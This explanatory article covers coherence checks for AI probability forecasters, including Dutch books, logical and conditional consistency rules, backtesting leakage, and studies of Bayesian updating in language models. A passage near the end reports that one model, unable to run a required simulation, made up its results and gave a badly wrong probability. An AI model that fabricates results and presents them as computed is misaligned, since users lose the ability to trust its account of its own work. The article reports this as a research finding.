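# Testing the probabilistic coherence of AI forecasters before their questions resolve

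## What a coherence test is and why forecasters are tested before outcomes are known

A coherence test can find errors in a set of probability forecasts before anyone knows how the events turn out. A forecaster here is any system that receives a question about the future and returns a probability. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea with a forecaster that gives 0.5 to "Will Trump be elected US president?" and 0.7 to "Will someone other than Trump be elected US president?" Exactly one of these events will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. We can therefore tell before the election that at least one of them is wrong, though we can't tell which from the probabilities alone.

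A set of forecasts is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. Many papers call this property consistency. Each check in a coherence test applies one rule of probability to a few related questions, and a failed check is called a violation. Some checks are inequalities. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give the example of a forecaster that puts 50% on Argentina winning the 2026 World Cup. To be coherent, it must put at least 50% on Argentina surviving the group stage, because no team can win the tournament without doing so.

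### Questions, forecasts and scores

The forecasting questions that Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues collected each have a title, a body with detailed criteria for deciding the answer, and a date. A question's resolution is the moment its outcome becomes known. The word also refers to the outcome itself, which can be yes, no, or void if the question lapses.

Getting a probability from a language model takes little more than a prompt. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) showed each of 15 models a stock's previous 60 daily returns, told it to act as a forecaster, and asked for the probability, to four decimal places, that a coming return would fall in a certain range. They asked each question in a fresh session so that no answer could influence another.

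Some forecasters search the web before they give a probability. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a language model first writes up to four search queries. One is for the rule and source that will settle the question, another is for the latest news, and the rest are for how often similar events occur and why the likely outcome might not happen. The forecasting model then reads the question, the criteria, the current time and the search results, and returns a probability with a short rationale.

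The usual measure of accuracy after questions resolve is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the answer is yes and 0.49 if it is no. Answering 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare, because low scores are easier to get on rare events. A forecaster that gives the correct 5% to events that happen 5% of the time can expect a score of 0.0475.

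The Brier score also makes precise the claim that the Trump pair was wrong before the outcome was known. Changing the forecasts from 0.5 and 0.7 to 0.4 and 0.6 improves the pair's average score whoever wins, from 0.37 to 0.36 if Trump does and from 0.17 to 0.16 if someone else does. Finding this coherent pair took no knowledge of politics. Only the average is sure to improve, however, because if Trump wins, 0.4 was a worse forecast of his winning than 0.5.

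### Waiting for outcomes

The soundest way to evaluate a forecaster is to ask open questions, wait for them to resolve, and score the answers, but this is slow. The Good Judgment Project, the best-known forecasting tournament for humans, resolved about 500 questions in four years, according to *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, an analysis by FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents. The forecasting platform Metaculus has scored about 12,000 in roughly a decade, many of them recently and through an automated pipeline. Someone who must choose today between two systems for questions about 2040 can't wait for those questions to resolve.

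Even a large number of resolved questions may not be enough to rank good systems, because the differences between them are small. FutureSearch compared nine agents on the same 1,430 questions and found a statistically significant difference in accuracy for 22 of the 36 pairs. The four agents behind the leader had Brier scores within 0.004 of each other, too close to rank with this data. The number of questions needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference. If 1,430 questions are just enough to detect a given gap, detecting one half as large takes about 5,700.

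Andrews and Sarkar had the same difficulty with stock returns. Their 15 models scored between 0.1966 and 0.2157, and only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed by more than sampling error could explain.

Tao and colleagues found that switching a model from one commercial search service to another changed its Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the spread between the models they tested. If each system does its own searching, a better score may therefore reflect what it found more than how well it reasoned.

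### Backtesting and leakage

To avoid the wait, researchers usually backtest. They take questions that have already resolved, restrict the forecaster to what people knew at some earlier date, and score its forecasts immediately. FutureSearch tested agents on its 1,430 questions this way, giving them a frozen copy of the web to read. Later information is hard to keep out and gets in through several routes.

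A language model learns from text written up to a cutoff date. If a country went into recession before that date, a question about whether the recession would happen tests recall rather than forecasting. Testers therefore prefer questions that resolved after the cutoff, but published cutoff dates are approximate. Paleka, Goel and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. It normally answered that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023. When the prompt put the cutoff in that month, it gave the correct day. The researchers acknowledge that this could have been a good guess, since the press was already discussing a visit in October.

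A little leakage goes a long way. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model it as a pull towards the truth:

P = (1 − w) · H + w · Y

Here H is the forecast the model would have made without the leak, Y is the outcome, and w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the leak. The leak reduces the error to (1 − w) times the error of H, and the Brier score squares it. If w is one half, a score of 0.25 drops to 0.0625. This drop is three quarters of the undeserved improvement that a full leak would give.

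Zhang and Stadie also examined the standard audit for leakage, which compares a model's scores before and after its cutoff. They gave five leading models only questions that had resolved after their cutoffs, split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half, and checked whether scores were better on the earlier half. This was true for four of the five, although none could have had the answers in its training data. A model's training data is legitimately more informative about the months close to its cutoff, and testers cannot distinguish that advantage from memorised outcomes using scores alone. Zhang and Stadie conclude that a backtest is still usable if the tester has an outside reference, such as a second model that was certainly not trained on the answers.

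Search engines leak more information from after a question opens. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 resolved questions and searched Google with its date filter set to the day each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. One question, opened in 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database that was first published in 2017 but that its editors had kept updating through 2023. On 93 questions with strongly leaking pages, the same model scored 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read the leaking ones.

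When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the questions had settled, they found results that practically revealed the outcome for up to 92% of questions. To avoid this, they record the search results every two days while a question is still open and replay them later. This deals with the filter problem, but the results have to be collected in advance, and all of their questions close within 14 days.

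The choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 runs a backtest that includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out that the answer has to be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a yes could not have resolved yet. A forecaster that can work out the date of the test can therefore answer correctly without considering the Queen's health.

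None of the remedies works for long-horizon questions. Backtesting a ten-year question requires a forecast date ten years in the past, and FutureSearch notes that every current model's training text covers those ten years. Other questions have no past equivalent. Before 2020, for example, there was no set of resolved questions about a pandemic like COVID-19.

A coherence test can use questions that haven't resolved yet, so there are no answers to leak, and it works the same way for questions about next month as for questions about 2040. Leakage would also distort a coherence test on resolved questions, because a model that had memorised every outcome would answer 0 or 1 every time and appear perfectly coherent.

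### Dutch books and de Finetti's theorem

These tests are based on a betting argument from the philosophy of probability. The argument treats a forecaster's probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A forecaster that gives the two events in the Trump example probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 should therefore regard 50 cents and 70 cents as fair prices for their tickets. A trader sells the forecaster both tickets for $1.20.

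| Outcome | Ticket on Trump, bought for $0.50 | Ticket on someone else, bought for $0.70 | Forecaster's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump is elected | +$0.50 | −$0.70 | −$0.20 |
| Someone else is elected | −$0.50 | +$0.30 | −$0.20 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, made at the forecaster's own probabilities, that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. If the two probabilities had added up to 0.8, the trader would have bought both tickets for 80 cents and collected $1. If they add up to exactly 1, the trader can't guarantee a profit by buying or selling both tickets.

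The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti stated the general result that forecasts for a finite collection of events are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them, meaning a set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss. If a thorough search finds no Dutch book, the forecasts are coherent for the events in question, because incoherent forecasts always allow one. If the search finds one, the forecasts are incoherent, because coherent forecasts never allow one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits Lehman and Kemeny with independent proofs of this second claim in 1955. Andrews and Sarkar search for Dutch books with a linear program, a standard method of optimisation.

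The British philosopher Frank Ramsey had mentioned the danger of a Dutch book earlier, in passing, in the essay "Truth and Probability". De Finetti introduced the terms "coherent" and "incoherent" in 1937. Philosophers have argued since about what the theorem proves about rational belief. A person with incoherent beliefs can refuse to bet, and a bookie who reversed every bet in the table would give the forecaster a sure gain of 20 cents. These objections count against the view that incoherence is irrational because it costs money. They matter little for a coherence test, which uses the bets only to measure incoherence. Nobody trades against the models that Andrews and Sarkar study, and the two treat the guaranteed profit as the size of the incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar also leave open whether the probabilities a model states correspond to anything it believes.

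Software engineers had meanwhile developed a similar idea, called metamorphic testing. They run a program several times on related inputs and check whether the outputs are related as they should be, which is useful when nobody knows the correct output for any one input. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues applied this method to AI systems, testing chess evaluations, legal judgments, and forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and found inconsistencies in all three. They were preparing for systems whose answers are better than any human's, so that no human could mark them. In 2024, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built ten checks specifically for forecasters.

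### Coherent and wrong

A violation proves an error, though the error may be trivial, since a language model seldom returns exactly the same number twice. Passing proves much less, because forecasts can be coherent without being right. Probabilities that correctly reflect the available evidence are coherent because they all come from one distribution, but forecasts that all come from one foolish distribution are coherent too. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%. It gives 1 to each event that would be true in that future and 0 to each that would be false, so its answers never contradict one another.

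A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check, because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1, and it passes any check that two wordings of a question get the same answer. FutureSearch calls such an agent "perfectly consistent and useless". It is useless, but it is not perfectly consistent. In an election that exactly one of three candidates will win, it gives each candidate 50%, for a total of 150%. A trader who sells it a ticket on each candidate, paying $1 if that candidate wins, takes in $1.50 and pays out $1. The forecaster looked coherent only because the tester had stopped at questions and their opposites. Adding related events to a test can reveal a hidden violation and cannot cancel one already found. More questions would not help against the forecaster that believes in the 150% rise, though, so the tester has to wait to see what the stock market does.

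## Checks without conditions: negation, paraphrase, implication, conjunction and disjunction

The simplest coherence checks use yes-or-no questions about events, with no "if" in them. Paleka and colleagues run seven such checks, and *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) extends two of them to longer lists of events. F(P) is the probability a forecaster gives to event P.

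### One event in two wordings

The negation check requires

F(P) + F(not-P) = 1

because P either happens or doesn't. One Metaculus question asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars by the end of 2030, and its criteria require at least one of them to go outside. The negation therefore has to include a landing after which nobody leaves the craft. A forecaster that leans towards yes might give 0.6 to the question and 0.6 to its negation, for a total of 1.2. One that overlooks the word "not" might give 0.05 to both, for a total of 0.1.

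The paraphrase check requires a forecaster to give the same probability for two wordings of one question. "Will Russia land astronauts on the Moon and bring them back safely before 1 January 2030?" means the same as "By the end of 2029, will Russian astronauts have landed on the Moon and returned safely?" Any difference between the answers must come from the wording or from chance variation between runs. The forecaster that leans towards yes can pass because it leans the same way both times. The one that overlooks "not" can also pass.

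### Implication and nested events

If P can't happen without Q, then F(P) ≤ F(Q). Argentina's World Cup chances are one example, and deadlines and numerical thresholds provide many more. A Mars landing by 2030, for instance, is also a landing by 2035. Yuan and colleagues imagine a forecaster that gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The chance of winning by at least 1% but less than 5% would then be 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10.

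Asking about a series of thresholds tests whether a forecaster takes account of the number in the question. People often take too little account of it, a bias known as scope insensitivity. However, a forecaster that ignores the number and gives 0.45 at every threshold passes, because the rule allows equal probabilities. The tester can catch this by adding a question about a win of at least 1% but less than 5%. The other answers imply a probability of 0 for such a win, but the forecaster is unlikely to give that answer.

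### Conjunction and disjunction

Paleka and colleagues pair two questions about AI policy. P is that the United States passes a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, and Q is that Canada implements a nationwide AI policy before 2028. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to P and 0.7 to Q. The probability of both can't be above 0.6, because they can't both happen unless P does. It can't be very low either. P fails with probability 0.4 and Q with probability 0.3, so the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.7. That leaves at least 0.3 for both. In general,

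max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P and Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q))

The 0 is needed because F(P) + F(Q) − 1 is negative when both events are unlikely.

"P or Q" means that at least one of the two happens. It must be at least as probable as the likelier event, and its probability can't exceed the sum of the two or 1:

max(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ F(P or Q) ≤ min(1, F(P) + F(Q))

In the example, "or" must lie between 0.7 and 1.

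Now suppose the forecaster gives 0.5 to "and" and 0.95 to "or". Both numbers are within their bounds, but they don't fit together. Once "and" is 0.5, the probabilities of the other combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Canada acts | Canada doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US acts | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| US doesn't | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

At least one country acts in three of the four combinations, and these add up to 0.8. The forecast of 0.95 is therefore 0.15 too high. The rule behind this is

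F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q)

The left side counts the outcomes in which both events happen twice. So does the right side, once in each term.

Checking this identity can't replace checking the bounds. A forecaster that mixed up "and" and "or" would give 0.5 to "or" and 0.8 to "and". The two still add up to 1.3, so the identity holds, but 0.5 is below the minimum for "or" and 0.8 is above the maximum for "and".

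A second identity avoids the double counting:

F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(not-P and Q)

At least one of the two countries acts if the United States acts, or if it doesn't and Canada does. In the table, these two cases have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to 0.8. A forecaster that overlooks "the United States does not act" might give the second case nearly the full 0.7 that it gives to Canada acting. The sum would then be about 1.3, but a probability can't exceed 1.

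### The conjunction fallacy

People readily break the upper bound on "and". Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman named Linda as outspoken, very bright and, in her student days, deeply concerned with social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, even though a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. They argued that people judge how well each statement fits Linda, and that mentioning feminism improves the fit.

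They found the same error in forecasts. In October 1980, after Björn Borg's fifth Wimbledon title, they asked 93 people to suppose that he reached the 1981 final and to rank possible results. Of these people, 72% ranked "lose the first set but win the match" as more likely than "lose the first set".

Experts did no better. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. No participant gave contradictory answers, since each saw only one version. A language model that answers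 each question in a fresh session also sees only one version at a time, but the same model gives both answers.

An extra detail is most misleading when it seems to explain the rest. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age detail was about a different man, only 29% made this error. A tester looking for conjunction errors should therefore choose a Q that could plausibly cause P.

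Psychologists disagree about how much of this is faulty reasoning. Ralph Hertwig argued that some people take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, and on that reading their answers are correct. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) addressed the dispute with experiments both sides had agreed on beforehand. To check for misreadings in the Borg study, Tversky and Kahneman had given 56 other students sequences of won and lost sets and asked which statements each sequence fitted. Nearly all read the statements as intended. According to the review *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, the effect still lacks a generally accepted explanation.

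Careful wording can at least rule out Hertwig's reading. In their combined question, Paleka and colleagues ask whether "both of the following" will occur and label the two events (a) and (b).

### Partitions and unpacking

A partition is a list of outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, so their probabilities must add up to 1. An event and its negation form a two-outcome partition. The earlier election example had three outcomes, so the forecaster that answered 50% to everything gave them probabilities that added up to 1.5.

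Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argue that people give probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Splitting an event into its parts, which they call unpacking, raises its judged probability. In one experiment, one group put the probability that a death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58%. Another group gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attack and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%. When there are only two alternatives, people's probabilities do add up to about 1.

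This pattern would arise if people pulled every estimate towards 50%. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* models a judgment as a small sample of imagined cases combined with a starting assumption that favours neither yes nor no. If the sample gets 80% of the weight, an event with probability p receives an average estimate of 0.8p + 0.1. The estimates for an event and its negation then add up to 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so a language model that hedged in this way would pass every negation check. But the estimates for a partition with four members add up to 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, and those for one with ten members add up to 1.8.

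When Yuan and colleagues tested a forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the mean squared error of the totals was 0.22 for partitions and 0.05 for negation pairs. Hedging is one possible reason for the difference. Another is that the total for a partition adds up more forecasts, and so includes more noise.

### Equalities and inequalities

Negation and paraphrase checks test for an exact equality, so almost any noise causes a failure. A forecaster that gives an event 48% on one run and 50% on the next will narrowly fail most of these checks, even if it has no systematic fault. Testers therefore allow a tolerance. Paleka and colleagues set theirs so that a negation pair fails at about 50% and 60%.

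Inequalities are easier to satisfy than equalities because they allow a range of forecasts. If the forecasts for P and Q are 0.6 and 0.7, the forecast for "P and Q" can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. A forecaster that answered every question with a random number between 0 and 1 would almost never satisfy an equality, but it would pass half of all implication checks and a sixth of the checks on "and". On questions from forecasting platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of negation checks and 27% of implication checks, although it also failed 48% of the checks on "or", which is an inequality.

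A tester can make an implication check more demanding by choosing events with similar probabilities. A forecast for a Mars landing by 2030 could be far too high and still be below the forecast for 2050, but comparing it with the forecast for 2031 would probably reveal the error. But when two forecasts should be this close, noise alone can reverse their order.

### Choosing a mix of checks

Some checks miss the same bad forecasters. The last column of this table is for a forecaster that moves each correct probability part of the way to 50%.

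| Check | 0% to everything | 50% to everything | Correct forecasts pulled towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | fails | passes | passes |
| Paraphrase | passes | passes | passes |
| Implication and nesting | passes | passes | passes |
| Bounds on "and" and "or" | passes | passes | passes |
| F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | passes | passes | passes |
| F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(not-P and Q) | passes | fails | fails |
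| Partition with three or more members | fails | fails | fails |

A good mix should therefore include negation and at least one of the last two checks. A forecaster that always gives the same answer can't pass both negation and the identity with "not-P and Q", because it would have to answer 0.5 to pass the first and 0 to pass the second. Long partitions are the most revealing, but many questions don't have a natural one. When Yuan and colleagues had a language model write related questions for 1,587 test questions, it produced a nested series for every one but a partition with three or more members for only 404.

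The bounds on "and" and "or" are still worth including because they expose conjunction errors and confusion between the two words. Doing well on one check also does not reliably predict doing well on the others. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers to fit particular checks, its results on the other checks did not reliably improve.

A forecaster can pass all of these checks without understanding how two events are connected. Suppose it treats the American and Canadian decisions as independent, multiplies 0.6 by 0.7 to get 0.42 for "and", and gives 0.88 for "or". These forecasts are coherent, but 0.42 is too low if Canada is likely to follow the American example.

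A forecaster can also pass every check on every pair of events and still be incoherent. Suppose it gives each of three countries a 0.5 chance of passing an AI law. For any two of them, it gives a 0.1 chance that both pass one, a 0.9 chance that at least one does, and a 0.4 chance that the second does but the first doesn't. Each pair is coherent. But the three probabilities add up to 1.5, and correcting for double counting removes at most 0.1 for each pair, or 0.3 in total, so the probability that at least one country passes a law would have to be at least 1.2, which is impossible.

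Checking three events at a time would expose this case but miss some others. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten candidates an 11% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. Any nine of these forecasts add up to 99%, which is coherent, so the error appears only when the tester adds up all ten and gets 110%. With more candidates, finding the error could require adding up a hundred or a thousand forecasts, so checks on small groups of questions can't guarantee coherence. To establish that a set of forecasts is coherent, a tester has to examine all of it together, as Andrews and Sarkar do with their linear program.

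## Checks on conditional forecasts and on updating by Bayes' rule

A conditional question asks whether one event will happen if another does, such as "If the United States passes its AI law before 2028, will Canada implement a nationwide AI policy before 2028?" These questions help check whether a forecaster's answers agree about how two events are connected. The forecaster that treated the two decisions as independent gave a probability of 0.6 to the United States acting and 0.42 to both countries acting. If it also gives Canada a 0.8 probability of acting if the United States does, its answers conflict, because 0.6 × 0.8 is 0.48, not 0.42.

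### The product rule

Let F(Q | P) stand for the probability that a forecaster gives to Q on the condition that P happens. The product rule is

F(P) × F(Q | P) = F(P and Q)

Paleka and colleagues use this rule as a check, along with a version for three events:

F(P) × F(Q | P) × F(R | P and Q) = F(P and Q and R)

Suppose R is Mexico passing an AI law, and the forecaster gives this a 0.5 chance if the other two countries have acted. The probability that all three act must then be 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. Errors compound when probabilities are multiplied, so if each of the three factors is 10% too high, the product is about 33% too high.

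A forecaster that answers 50% to every question fails the product rule, which requires a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that both events happen. A forecaster that ignores conditions altogether can still pass. For example, its answers are consistent if it gives a 0.6 probability that the United States acts, 0.7 that Canada acts whether or not the United States does, and 0.42 that both act. The check detects a forecaster that accounts for the connection between the events in one answer but overlooks it in another.

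### Hypothetical evidence

P can happen together with Q or without it. Applying the product rule to each case and adding the results gives the law of total probability:

F(P) = F(P | Q) × F(Q) + F(P | not-Q) × (1 − F(Q))

The law of total probability can be used to check how a forecaster treats evidence it doesn't have yet. Suppose the forecaster gives Q a probability of 0.5, and gives P a probability of 0.5 if Q happens and 0.3 if Q doesn't. Its probability for P must then be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.4. A forecast of 0.3 for P would be a violation, because it would be consistent with the other forecasts only if Q were certain not to happen.

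The right-hand side is a weighted average, so F(P) must lie between the two conditional forecasts whatever F(Q) is. A forecast of 0.6 for P would therefore be incoherent even if the tester did not know how likely Q was.

A forecaster that gives every question the same probability passes this check, since the average of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.5. The check therefore works best alongside the product rule. Both seem worth including because, in experiments by Paleka and colleagues, scores on some conditional checks had a correlation of over 0.9 with accuracy.

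### Bayes' rule as a check

The product rule works in either order, because "P and Q" is the same event as "Q and P":

F(P) × F(Q | P) = F(P and Q) = F(Q) × F(P | Q)

Dividing by F(Q) gives Bayes' rule:

F(P | Q) = F(P) × F(Q | P) / F(Q)

When Q is evidence about P, statisticians call F(P) the prior, F(Q | P) the likelihood and F(P | Q) the posterior. In the example above, the coherent prior was 0.4, Q had a probability of 0.5, and the posterior was 0.5. The likelihood must therefore be 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.625. If the forecaster states 0.9 instead, it is incoherent, although its other four answers are consistent with each other. The tester can detect the inconsistency without asking about "P and Q".

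Bayes' rule also exposes a forecaster that confuses "P given Q" with "Q given P". If it gives both the same nonzero probability, it must also give P and Q equal probabilities to be coherent.

Dividing by F(Q) amplifies noise when Q is rare. A change in F(Q) from 0.01 to 0.02 could easily be noise, but it halves the posterior that the rule requires. A tester can avoid this by comparing the products F(P) × F(Q | P) and F(Q) × F(P | Q) instead, since the same change in F(Q) shifts their difference by at most 0.01.

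### What "given" means

A conditional question becomes void if its condition fails. The seller of a ticket on Canada acting if the United States does must therefore refund the price if the United States doesn't act. This refund lets a trader enforce the product rule with a Dutch book. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to the United States acting, 0.8 to Canada acting if it does, and only 0.3 to both acting. A trader buys a ticket on both acting from the forecaster, and sells the forecaster a conditional ticket and 0.8 of a ticket on the United States acting.

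| Outcome | Ticket on both, bought for $0.30 | Conditional ticket, sold for $0.80 | 0.8 of a US ticket, sold for $0.48 | Trader's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US doesn't act | −$0.30 | $0 (refunded) | +$0.48 | +$0.18 |
| US acts, Canada doesn't | −$0.30 | +$0.80 | −$0.32 | +$0.18 |
| Both act | +$0.70 | −$0.20 | −$0.32 | +$0.18 |

The trader gains 18 cents in every case, which is the difference between 0.6 × 0.8 and 0.3.

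A forecaster might assume that the question resolves to "no" when the condition fails. It would then estimate the probability that both countries act, and might answer 0.48 when it should answer 0.8. It would fail the check even if its reasoning about the two countries were sound.

"Given Q" is also easy to misread as "if someone brings Q about". For example, a question might ask whether there will be a recession this year, given that the central bank makes an emergency cut in interest rates. Central banks make such cuts when they see trouble coming, so a cut is a bad sign. A forecaster might reasonably put the chance of a cut at 20%, and the chance of a recession at 60% with a cut and 15% without one, which makes 24% overall. But if it reads the question as asking what a cut would do to the economy, it might answer 10% instead of 60%, since lower rates encourage spending. The law of total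 probability would then require 14% overall instead of 24%, and the tester would record a violation caused by how the forecaster read "given". Wording the condition as a discovery ("suppose you learn that the bank has made an emergency cut") makes this less likely.

Learning that Q has happened also differs from supposing it. The news contains more than Q, so a forecast made after reading it can properly differ from the earlier conditional forecast. For example, a forecaster who supposes that the United States passes its AI law before 2028 must allow for its passing in the last week of 2027, when Canada would have no time to follow. If the forecaster instead reads in January 2027 that the law has passed, they also learn that Canada has almost a year to follow.

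### Forecasts before and after the evidence

The checks so far all compare forecasts made at the same time with the same information. They test whether a forecaster's stated conditional forecasts are coherent, but they don't test what it will do when evidence arrives.

To test whether a forecaster updates by Bayes' rule, the tester can ask for the probability of P given Q, then tell the forecaster that Q has happened and ask for the probability of P again. If the forecaster said 0.5 before and has learned nothing else relevant, it should say 0.5 now. It could jump to 0.9 instead, even if its forecasts were coherent both before and after the jump.

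The martingale property requires a forecaster's expected future belief to equal its present belief. In the example, the forecaster expects to be at 0.5 if Q happens and at 0.3 if it doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely, so its expected future belief is 0.4, the same as its present belief. Any forecaster has this property if its conditional forecasts are coherent and it updates according to them. Its forecasts can change a great deal, but nobody should be able to predict an average rise or fall from the information it already has. If a forecaster is at 0.4 and its expected forecast for next month is 0.6, it should move to 0.6 today.

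Detecting a violation of this property takes many questions or many repetitions, because a rise from 40% to 70% on a single question may be a correct response to good evidence. A forecaster that never changes its forecasts passes the test very easily.

### Updates compared with a model's own likelihoods

Several experiments use Bayes' rule to calculate what a language model's posterior should be and compare it with the one it gives. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, did this with seven models and a dataset of diabetes diagnoses. They showed a model a random selection of a patient's measurements and asked for the probability that the patient was diabetic, then revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. To get the likelihoods, they also asked how probable those remaining measurements were for a patient with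 diabetes and for one without.

The mean squared difference between the stated and the calculated posterior was 0.06 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other six models. A value of 0.25 corresponds to a typical gap of 50 percentage points.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had a model play 40 games of 20 Questions, in which it tried to identify a hidden animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The animal was different in each game. After each answer, they asked the model, for each animal on a list of candidates, how probable it was that the animal fitted all the answers so far. They scaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and treated them as the model's posterior.

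For comparison, they asked the same model about one question at a time, for example how likely the answer to "Does it swim?" would be "yes" if the animal were a capybara. They then multiplied the likelihoods for each animal, starting from equal priors. Suppose the model gives three answers likelihoods of 0.9 each for a sea otter, and 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 for a capybara. The products are 0.729 and 0.405, so if these are the only candidates, the otter should get 64%. If the model rates the overall fit at 0.8 for the otter and 0.7 for the capybara, the otter gets only 53%, which is inconsistent with the model's own likelihoods whether or not those are accurate.

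When they had to answer without reasoning first, all five models moved far from the calculated posterior after a few questions. By the end, the average probability they gave the correct animal was more than 30 percentage points below that of a program that did the Bayesian updating itself and chose its own questions. Three of the models could also reason at length before answering, which brought all three much closer to the calculated posterior. Google's Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

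Two features of the design make the size of these effects uncertain. The researchers read the non-reasoning models' probabilities from how strongly they favoured "Yes" over "No" as the next word, but had the reasoning models write their probabilities out, so some of the improvement may come from the change in method. Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the answers are independent once the animal is known. A model might give a brown bear 0.6 for "Does it swim?" and 0.6 for "Does it spend time in water?" because it is unsure how strictly to take the questions. A lenient player would probably say "yes" to both, so the chance of two yeses is well above the 0.36 that multiplying gives. A model that allowed for this would appear to update badly.

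### Bad likelihoods or bad updating

If a forecaster's stated posterior differs from the one calculated from its prior and likelihoods, at least one of those stated probabilities is wrong, but the check can't identify which. For example, a doctor might be poor at estimating how often a symptom occurs among people with a disease, yet good at recognising the disease in a patient. Replacing the doctor's diagnoses with ones calculated from those estimates would make them less accurate.

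Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found something similar in language models. They tested several methods of having a model take in evidence and measured how far each update departed from Bayes' rule, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the task than an exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities about the world were wrong, since Bayes' rule makes the best use of evidence only when the probabilities put into it are right.

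The diabetes experiment gave the opposite result. For six of the seven models, all except OpenAI's GPT-4o, the calculated posterior predicted the diagnosis better than the stated one, so the likelihoods contained useful information that the models failed to use. Their stated posteriors were even less accurate than their priors, which means these models would have done better to ignore the additional measurements.

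Both of these comparisons depend on knowing the correct answers. Another way to test whether a model updates correctly is to give it the likelihoods, so that it can't get them wrong. Filbry and colleagues did this with invented proteins, giving each model the prior and the exact distribution of every measurement. In one example, Bayes' rule gave the two remaining candidates probabilities of 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma 4 31B got both numbers right with reasoning, but without it answered 0.643 and 0.357, an error that must have come from updating because the likelihoods were supplied.

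A harder version had no exact formula and required a simulation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, so it made up the results. It gave a probability of 0.847 for a protein whose correct probability was about 0.26. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and answered 0.266.

Errors can also come from the prior. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) gave models sequences of flips of a biased coin. The models broadly followed Bayes' rule, and most of their error came from poor priors about the coin. In an example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a system that proposes and tests scientific hypotheses, the model's updated estimate left out its prior entirely. The model initially gave a hypothesis a high probability, but lowered it to 0.51 after seeing some evidence. Combining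 the prior and the evidence explicitly gave 0.74.

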